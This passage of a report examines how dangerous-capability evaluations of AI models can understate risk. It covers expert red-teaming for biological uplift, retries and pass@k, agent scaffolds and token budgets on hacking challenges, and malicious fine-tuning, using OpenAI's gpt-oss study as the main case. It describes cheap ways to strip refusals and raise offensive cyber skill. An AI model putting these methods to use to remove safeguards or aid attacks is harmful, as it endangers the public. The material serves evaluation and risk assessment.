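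Anthropic also asked specialists in biological defence, some from the consultancy Deloitte, to red-team Mythos 5. They mostly tested an earlier helpful-only version with web search and research tools. Two biologists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Chemists rated its help as at or near specialist level, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert.

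The same testers found serious weaknesses. The model tended to propose complicated designs rather than simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it made occasional errors that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. It often detected a flaw in a request but carried on anyway. Red-teamers are well placed to find such problems, but their overall ratings are less reliable because they graded the feasibility of some scenarios themselves and had no comparison group to show what they would have achieved without the model.

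Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It still judged that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold, which requires that a model be able to replace the scarce, world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need. A model that raised a team's chance of success from 10% to 20% would give substantial uplift, but it would not meet the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

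Anthropic's main reasons were that the model rarely produced original ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. It also pointed out that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision. This last reason is weak for the adversary in question, because a well-resourced team could hire people with those skills, as Anthropic did for its own exercises.

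Anthropic said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models, and it added safeguards anyway. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that restrict advanced biology, and only vetted users can access the model's full biological capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, again describes two forms of one model, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards in the public one.

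Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 in February included expert red-teaming, a virology uplift trial and tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They could not rule out that the model could help state programmes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the evaluation process was breaking down.

### How much an expert has to gain

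One view is that experts gain little from a model because they already know most of what it could tell them. A member of one RAND team said the model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the literature. RAND's later cyberattack trial weakly supports this view, because models seemed to help novices more than people with a technical background.

The opposing view is that experts can spot errors, ask better questions and use a partial answer. In OpenAI's sample of conversations, the experts asked more detailed questions than the students. The chemists' work with Mythos 5 supports this view more directly, since Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. In biology, the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and participants needed their own knowledge to separate promising ideas from speculation.

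Both views can be right about different steps. A virologist may learn nothing about virology from a model but a great deal about chemistry or engineering. The model's help matters most at the step that is holding up the virologist's work. An average over many steps, most of which the virologist could already do, would hide that help.

Time savings can also matter when the success rate per attempt stays the same. Suppose an expert team has six months, and each attempt takes six months and has a 30% chance of success. If a model cuts the time per attempt to two months, the team can make three attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 66%, provided the attempts are independent. A trial that allowed one attempt and recorded only whether it succeeded would show no uplift.

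### Practical limits

Tests with experts tend to be small because few people have the relevant expertise, and fewer still can spend weeks on a trial. In 2025 a single expert red-teamed Claude Opus 4 for help with novel weapons. Safety is another reason to limit the number of participants, because more people learn about biological threats with every trial. OpenAI kept its sample small partly for this reason. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and it confiscated the experts' phones during the sessions.

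The results are harder to check because OpenAI withheld its tasks and scoring rubrics, and Mouton and colleagues did not name the models they tested. Mouton and colleagues also used no classified information and did not require security clearances, so their teams may have lacked knowledge that a state's weapons scientists would have.

None of these studies tested a state programme. The closest was RAND's fictional private military company, which was doing preparatory work for a state's military campaign. Each RAND team had at most 240 person-hours. A hundred people working full time for six months, roughly where the top tiers for organisation and time begin in Zhang's table, would have about 104,000. Such a group could also build and test its designs, whereas Anthropic could not test the designs from Mythos 5 in a laboratory. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly capable state would have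 a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights.

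## Prompting, repeated attempts and agent scaffolds

RAND and Anthropic included people skilled with language models in their expert teams. Evaluators can also do much of this elicitation work without recruiting anyone, by rewriting the instructions, running the model many times, giving it tools or letting it work for longer. None of these techniques changes the model's weights, so an adversary could use them on a model available only through a company's API. In the notation used earlier, each technique adds a method to E(a) and may raise the maximum of p(a, e).

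Most public measurements of these methods come from cybersecurity, where software can score an attempt immediately. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a practice system or file.

### Better instructions

The easiest method is to write a clearer prompt. An evaluator can explain what counts as success, ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, or include worked examples, such as the three correct transcriptions in the archive's prompt.

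Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly increase a model's score. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested models on programs that each contained a flaw, using instructions that didn't mention it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, scored 0.26 out of 1 with 20 attempts at each program. After they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit the flaw, it scored up to 0.72. Real adversaries would tell the model what to look for, so 0.72 is the better estimate of what it could do for them.

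Evaluators can also revise the prompt after each failure, or have the model do it. The model reads the record of its failed attempt and writes advice for the next one, such as what to stop doing and what to try instead. Software then adds the advice to the prompt and starts a new attempt.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a task and then solve it on the next attempt with identical settings. Evaluators measure the benefit of retrying with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They could make exactly k attempts and note whether any worked, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Instead they usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate:

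pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the n−c that failed. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that k runs picked at random contain no success.

Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. Then pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. There are 792 ways to choose five runs from the 12, and 126 ways to choose five from the nine failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. Substituting the observed rate of 0.25 for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give about 0.76, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average because the observed rate is only an estimate.

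Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 5% to 57%, which corresponds to a 25% to 99% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

Evaluators score a whole benchmark by averaging pass@k over its tasks, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how often an adversary who keeps trying would succeed. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.5 on both pass@1 and pass@10. A model that solves every task half the time also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@10 is above 0.99. Evaluators therefore need to publish results for each task, or at least pass@k for several values of k.

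Majority voting keeps the most common of several answers, so it can make use of repeated attempts even when nobody knows which answer is right. Suppose an archive uses a model that reads a surname correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The majority of five readings is then correct 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. At least one of the five readings would be correct 99% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, but the archive benefits from that only if someone can tell which reading is correct.

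### When an adversary can use the higher figure

Pass@k describes an adversary's chance of success only if the target allows retries and the adversary can recognise success. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) classifies targets by whether an attacker can reset them. An attacker can reset a file on their own computer by making as many copies as they like, but can't reset a login page that locks the account after several failures. In the 12-run example, the relevant figure would be 0.84 for five attempts at the file and 0.25 for a target that allowed only one attempt.

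Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at any target that cannot be reset. This simplification is useful, but some real systems tolerate a few failures, and an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can move on to another. However, failed attempts may alert the defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents on realistic practice networks and found that results varied greatly from run to run and that agents left warning signals when they faced defences. An attacker who needs many attempts may therefore be detected and stopped before one succeeds.

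Many practice networks don't respond to an attack, which makes retries look more useful than they would be against an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on networks without a live defender. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a network of about 15 computers, the attackers compromised none of them. In a second scenario, Claude's defense cut the number of compromised computers by 45%.

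In biology, the difficulty of checking answers can limit an adversary more than the cost of generating them, as it did for the five-person group in the earlier worked profile. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the score from 0.50 to 0.78 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. On three benchmarks of mathematics and software work, it added only three to six percentage points.

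The gains were therefore largest where a user without the marking scheme would find it hardest to pick the best answer. A layperson choosing among ten pieces of medical advice should not expect to score 0.78. When McFadyen and colleagues gave credit only for a model's first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a second language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers. If that holds for harmful tasks, an adversary may need less domain skill to benefit from retries than the biology example assumes.

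### How scaffolds overturned earlier low scores

In 2024 two groups of researchers showed that evaluations had badly underestimated what existing models could do. Both groups changed the software around the models without changing the weights.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) is a set of security tests that includes finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were still far from doing well on these exercises. Glazunov and Brand thought the format made them unrealistically hard, because the model received an entire program and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

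Glazunov and Brand tested the models again with Naptime, a scaffold modelled on how a human security researcher works. The model could browse the code, run small scripts and watch how the program responded to different inputs. It could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and software checked whether it had succeeded. They also ran the original prompt many times without the scaffold, so their results for GPT-4 Turbo show how much repeated attempts and the scaffold each contributed.

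| Method | Buffer overflow tests | Memory corruption tests | Memory corruption tests, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold accounted for most of the improvement. In the memory corruption tests, neither the scaffold nor the retries helped much alone, but together they more than doubled the score. An evaluator who tried each method separately and dropped those with small effects would have missed most of this gain.

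The widely reported rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption is somewhat misleading. Some of the programs had an unintended, much easier solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. They had also added a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which alone doubled the model's score on the original tests from 0.16 to 0.32. The scaffold did little for weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the buffer overflow tests with 20 plain attempts and 0.21 with 20 Naptime attempts, probably because it could not reliably chain several tool calls. It also received the prompt that didn't mention a flaw, so a clearer prompt might have helped.

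The second case is InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them when the benchmark came out in 2023. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. EnIGMA, a more elaborate agent with special interactive tools, solved 72 of 100 later that year. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%, with a fairly simple agent.

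The jump from 72% to 95% partly reflects a different set of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues, at Palisade Research, left out 15 challenges that depended on dead web links, required vision or had other faults. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the remaining tasks. The improvement over the oldest design is easier to interpret, because the researchers reran that design on their 85 tasks. GPT-4o then solved 26 tasks (31%) in one attempt and 43 (51%) in ten. It solved 83% after they installed more tools, kept a longer history and had the model write a thought before each action, a method known as ReAct. The final agent had up to five attempts of 30 turns each and used a stronger model, o1-preview, to write a plan partway through.

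Turtayev and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time. Without the planning step, the agent solved 78 tasks instead of 81. Limiting it to ten turns reduced the total to 77. The total fell to 73 when they returned to the old way of reading the model's commands, which did not force replies into a fixed format. Many of the extra successes therefore came from ensuring that the software could read the model's commands. A more complicated method, Tree of Thoughts, which explores several next steps and keeps the most promising, did not outperform the simpler agent.

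Some models may have seen the challenges during training. After an agent guessed flags that belonged to other tasks, Turtayev and colleagues asked it to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them so quickly that the tasks may have been easy. Excluding all nine would still leave at least 72 successes out of 76, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the 95% success rate, though this doesn't rule out subtler help from the training data.

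### Five ways to improve an agent for under $36

Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent by hand over several weeks. Wei and colleagues (Princeton, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine) studied how much an adversary could achieve automatically with little computing power. They assumed the adversary could not use a stronger model or expert hints, because such help would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself, which may matter for legal liability.

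The agent consists of a model, a memory and a scaffold, and it works in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the memory stores what happened. This continues until the agent solves the task or has used N rounds. In the outer loop, the software clears the memory and starts a new attempt, up to k times. The adversary can improve the agent in five ways, which Wei and colleagues call degrees of freedom:

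- **Repeated sampling** increases k, the number of attempts.
- **Longer runs** increase N, the number of rounds in each attempt.
- **Prompt refinement** uses the record of each failed attempt to rewrite the next prompt.
- **Self-training** fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs.
- **Workflow refinement** has the model redesign the agent's procedure for planning, reasoning and using tools, then tests each version on practice tasks.

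Self-training and workflow refinement happen before an attack, and their benefits may carry over to many targets. Repeated sampling and prompt refinement happen during the attack and need a target that the adversary can reset. Against any other target, the adversary has to prepare the agent in advance or rely on one long run.

Wei and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from 2024. They used 90 of the InterCode challenges, with 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. The unimproved agent had an average success rate of 0.58 with one attempt of up to 20 rounds. With a budget of eight hours on an H100 GPU, the best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 0.81. They estimated the cost at less than $36.

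That comparison sets one attempt by the original agent against many by the improved one, which is right for a target that the adversary can reset. With only one attempt, the gains were smaller. Workflow refinement, for example, reduced the average number of failed test tasks from 16.2 to 13.2 out of 36. Extending runs beyond 40 rounds did not help, partly because the agent tended to get stuck repeating the same command.

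Wei and colleagues found that prompt refinement gave the largest gain, even though the eight-hour budget allowed at most 15 refined attempts, compared with 33 plain ones. Its advantage over plain resampling seems modest. After ten attempts, about 6.7 of the 36 tasks remained unsolved with refinement and 7.0 with plain resampling, and the gap had never reached one task. Either kind of retry cut failures by more than half, which is the stronger finding. Evaluators who want to report pass@k for refined prompts have to count successes directly, because the usual formula assumes that attempts don't influence one another.

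The self-training run was small. The agent attempted the practice tasks once, and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful attempts. They report that five passes through this data improved results on the test tasks for every value of k. Ten passes made the model's answers less varied, so retries helped less. However, the appendix appears to show slightly more failures on the test tasks after self-training (16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten) than before (16.2). The evidence for self-training is therefore weaker than the evidence for retries. Self-training also used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, which left little for repeated attempts.

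The study is good evidence that fixed, single-attempt tests can miss improvements that take few resources. It doesn't show how capable a current agent would be, because the model is old and the challenges were written for teenagers. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 challenges, the same agent solved fewer than three on an average attempt, and extending the run from 20 to 30 rounds made no real difference. Turtayev and colleagues had already solved 95% of InterCode with stronger models.

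Wei and colleagues argue that these methods could help less sophisticated adversaries because the methods don't require expert knowledge. This is true of domain expertise, and even an actor in Zhang's lowest financial tier, with under $1,000, could afford the computing. But the adversary still needs enough elicitation skill to run an open-weight model on rented chips and automate the loops.

Company evaluations had covered only part of this range. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier studies and reports, including system cards in which OpenAI gave models 12 attempts and Anthropic gave them 30. None of the seven tested refined prompts, self-training or automatically redesigned workflows.

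### Larger token budgets

By 2026 evaluators were paying more attention to how long each attempt could last. Earlier models usually stopped making progress after a while, so larger budgets mostly did little to improve their results. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), this began to change with models released around November 2025. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

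AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens. No model can hold that much text at once, so the scaffold used *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary when space runs out. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so the next five points would require another 50 million tokens.

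Even a poor adversary could afford these budgets. A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, is a more useful figure for an adversary. If each run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200 on average. With $1,000, an adversary could make 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed at least once, if the attempts were independent and the target allowed them. At $60 a run and the same success rate, $1,000 would pay for 16 attempts, with a 56% chance of at least one success.

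Token limits also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's *time horizon* on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In May 2026 AISI reported that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the two newest models had done much better than the trend predicted. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later that year, found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about two hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time.

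The larger budget makes such a difference because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to break into and work through The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even the larger limits may be too low. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the 14-hour figure is probably an underestimate.

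Extra tokens help more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised token limits well beyond those in most published evaluations and found gains of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was less than half a point on HealthBench and also small on two software benchmarks. Some published evaluations of the software benchmarks already allowed 7 million tokens or more, so the benefit of a larger budget depends partly on the size of the earlier one.

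Feedback helps explain where the gains appear. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its success rate by 9 percentage points when it received no feedback, and by 25 when it received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is much rarer in biology than in hacking, so the steep gains in hacking are weak evidence about gains in biology. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable.

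Many scores are published without the information needed to judge them. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of benchmark results, including system cards and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget and 56% didn't say how many times the model attempted each task. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, warns against putting a best-of-k score with a large budget on the same chart as a single-attempt score with a fixed one, because the difference may come entirely from the extra computing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets its budgets in dollars and tracks how success changes with spending. This is particularly useful for dangerous-capability evaluations, because readers can look up the result for an adversary with $50 or $5,000. METR's elicitation guidelines address how far evaluators should raise the budget before they stop.

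### Do elaborate scaffolds still matter?

A basic scaffold is still essential, because a model needs tools to act on a practice network and compaction to use 50 million tokens. It is less clear whether current models gain much from more complicated scaffolds, such as a team of specialised agents or a workflow designed for one kind of task.

Simple agents were already competitive in 2024, when Turtayev and colleagues matched or beat EnIGMA without its interactive tools. Some older scaffolds made up for weaknesses that newer models may no longer have. Wei and colleagues' agent failed about three of the 36 test tasks per attempt because the software could not read its output. The redesigned workflows eliminated those failures, but they would help much less with a model that reliably followed the required format.

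*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found that the choice of model mattered most, with Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of its rivals on every practice network. This suggests that evaluators should prioritise testing the strongest model available to the adversary. But the choice of scaffold could still affect how well that model performs.

Some evidence also favours specialised scaffolds. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes STRIATUM-CTF, a system that checks each command a model proposes and blocks any that the software cannot run. It finished first among 22 teams in a live university competition, ten points ahead of the best human team. The result is impressive for the system as a whole, but it does not show how much the scaffold contributed, because the same model did not also compete using a plain agent scaffold.

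AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although newer models made better use of long runs than older models did with the same type of scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple agent for their main experiments and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. More elaborate methods might raise the scores, perhaps by different amounts in different fields.

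Their comparison of long and short runs suggests that evaluators testing a recent model on a fixed budget should make sure each run is long enough before adding many restarts. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting a budget into ten attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though that result rests on only 12 problems.

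To find out whether a specialised scaffold adds anything, evaluators should run the same model in that scaffold and in a plain one, with the same tools, total tokens and number of attempts. Otherwise the specialised scaffold might score higher only because it uses more tokens. They should also repeat the comparison when a new model comes out, since GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score with the Naptime scaffold on tests where Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

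## Fine-tuning the model as an adversary would

An adversary who can fine-tune a model can change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt. Prompts, retries and scaffolds leave the weights unchanged. Evaluators who assume this adversary have to fine-tune the model themselves and then test the altered copy.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. In *supervised fine-tuning*, each step makes the model's output more like a set of worked answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and each step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

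An adversary can use either kind of training to stop a model refusing or to make it more skilled. Suppose the archive's model reads 70% of entries correctly but declines the 20 in every 100 that mention a cause of death. It then gets 56 entries right. If the archive trains it to stop declining, the score rises to 70, although the model reads no better than before. Further training on one clerk's handwriting might raise the score to 80. An archive that reported only the rise from 56 to 80 would credit fine-tuning with 24 points of new skill, when the model already had 14 of them. (These figures are invented.)

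Refusals are usually the easier target. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best defences designed to survive tampering lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to defeat.

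Adding skill is harder because the adversary needs good training material and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data limits attackers. They also cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, which suggests that a short fine-tuning run is better at exposing what a model knows than at teaching it a new field. Wei and colleagues' small self-training run fits this pattern, since its gains on hacking challenges were doubtful.

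### Who can do it

Anyone with the skill and the chips can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But people without the skill can download a copy that someone else has altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore assume that almost any adversary can get a version that doesn't refuse. They need the actor profile to decide whether the adversary could also fine-tune the model to be more capable.

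Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep private. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains and hosts the altered copy. The customer may be able to remove refusals or add skills, and several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite brought out harmful behaviour this way. However, the company can inspect the training data, filter the altered model's output and close the account. The customer may try to disguise harmful examples as innocent ones, and detecting this reliably is still an open problem.

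The company can also monitor how people use its models afterwards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

A thief who copies a closed model's weights has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads an open model. The hard parts are stealing the weights and finding enough hardware to run a frontier model. On RAND's scale of attackers, a group able to rob a well-defended developer would have professional staff and a large budget, so evaluators who include theft in a profile should normally allow fine-tuning too. An insider acting alone might have the skill to alter the stolen weights but not the money to do much training.

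### The adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because they thought that the model was far from the High threshold there and that a little more training would not close the gap.

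The assumed adversary understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect training data on harmful subjects. It has a computing budget of seven figures in dollars but could not train a model of the same quality from scratch. This places it in the fourth tier of Zhang's table for both technical sophistication and money. Wallace and colleagues do not specify how large the adversary's team is or how much time it has.

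OpenAI's researchers played the adversary themselves, using the reinforcement-learning system the company uses for its own reasoning models. Few outside groups would have anything as good, so the simulated adversary was more skilled at elicitation than most real ones would be. It probably had less time, though. OpenAI asked outside reviewers for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, whereas a real group might work on the problem for months.

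OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns a novice, who could hardly do this training but could download the result from someone who had.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues first trained a version of the model that refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and performed as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained the model on specialist biology material and on using a web browser, and tested it with four sets of questions.

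| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% (experts' consensus) | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
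| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Significantly better |

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On Gryphon Free Response, for example, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline. Training on specialist data seems to have added much less, at least with the data OpenAI could assemble. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts, even though OpenAI had created training material aimed at that weakness. An adversary would therefore get most of the benefit from removing refusals and adding a browser, which is the easier part of the work.

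Majority voting didn't help either. Wallace and colleagues found that it did not raise the scores.

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in biology, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that was weaker overall should be below High too. But o3 was close to the threshold. As METR points out, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, with ProtocolQA the exception. And by July 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss was well below the threshold.

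The models scored closer together in external tests by SecureBio. On average across four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio finished testing before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the comparison includes neither.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools. They used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the rivals' refusals, and they estimated the value of browsing from a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an adversary could get from those models. For a decision about marginal risk, the error is on the cautious side, because it exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which was still small. But the comparison does not measure how dangerous DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 would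 be in the hands of the same adversary. That would require spending a similar amount on fine-tuning each of them.

### The cyber results

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which it could use a terminal and a web browser. They reserved professional-level challenges and five practice networks, or cyber ranges, for the final test. OpenAI rated four of the ranges easy and one medium, and the researchers expected a security professional could solve all five.

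The training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or did worse. On the ranges, all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints.

The methods that had worked in biology helped little with the cyber tasks. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing also helped little, because the fine-tuned model didn't try it in 74% of runs and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Gpt-oss had already had extensive training in this kind of work.

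The researchers then tried training on successful runs by a stronger model, and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far an adversary could get by retrying, with a variant of the usual formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the estimated chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A value below 1 means later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures, so each adds less. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores they had and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

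They call the estimate naive, and it extrapolates from far fewer attempts. It also seems inconsistent with their remark that even 50% would take hundreds of attempts. Under the formula, k^α doubles between 50% and 75%, so 50% would take about 184 attempts if they were independent and about 92 if α were 0.5.

Even if the figure of 367 attempts is right, it may not be much of an obstacle. AISI reported a cost of $10 per run for much longer attempts with newer models. At that price, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, a small sum for an adversary with a million dollars. Wallace and colleagues think this many retries could be feasible for well-resourced actors who work offline, such as by searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone who needs to stay hidden on a live system.

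These results describe models from mid-2025, and newer open-weight models have made the absolute scores a poor guide to the capabilities an adversary can now download. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model matches or beats some leading closed models in certain categories. The study is now more useful as a method for testing new models than as a measure of the risk from open weights.

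### How far short of the worst case?

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons their results may have fallen short of the model's full potential. Their training sets were small and uneven. For example, they had many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved results by dividing work among several agents. And they did not try further pre-training, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

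Some of the measurements also had margins of error several percentage points wide, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Test scores don't measure how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it invents facts, either of which could affect its value to an adversary.

The most important of these gaps is probably the limited training data, because the study assumes an adversary who can collect data on harmful subjects. A group with a virologist on its staff, or with its own collection of real attacks, might have better material than OpenAI gathered for the experiment. The study estimates the worst case much better than tests on the released model could, but its estimate is still a lower bound.

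OpenAI's summary of the evidence changed slightly between versions of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. That is a claim about marginal risk, and they caution that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

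### METR's review

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to examine its method. METR saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts and preliminary results from a fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini. It did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to the earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

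METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Some visibly improved the experiment. After METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. METR also advised using data more like the test, so OpenAI created the training material on faulty protocols. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, and the published study gives results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed.

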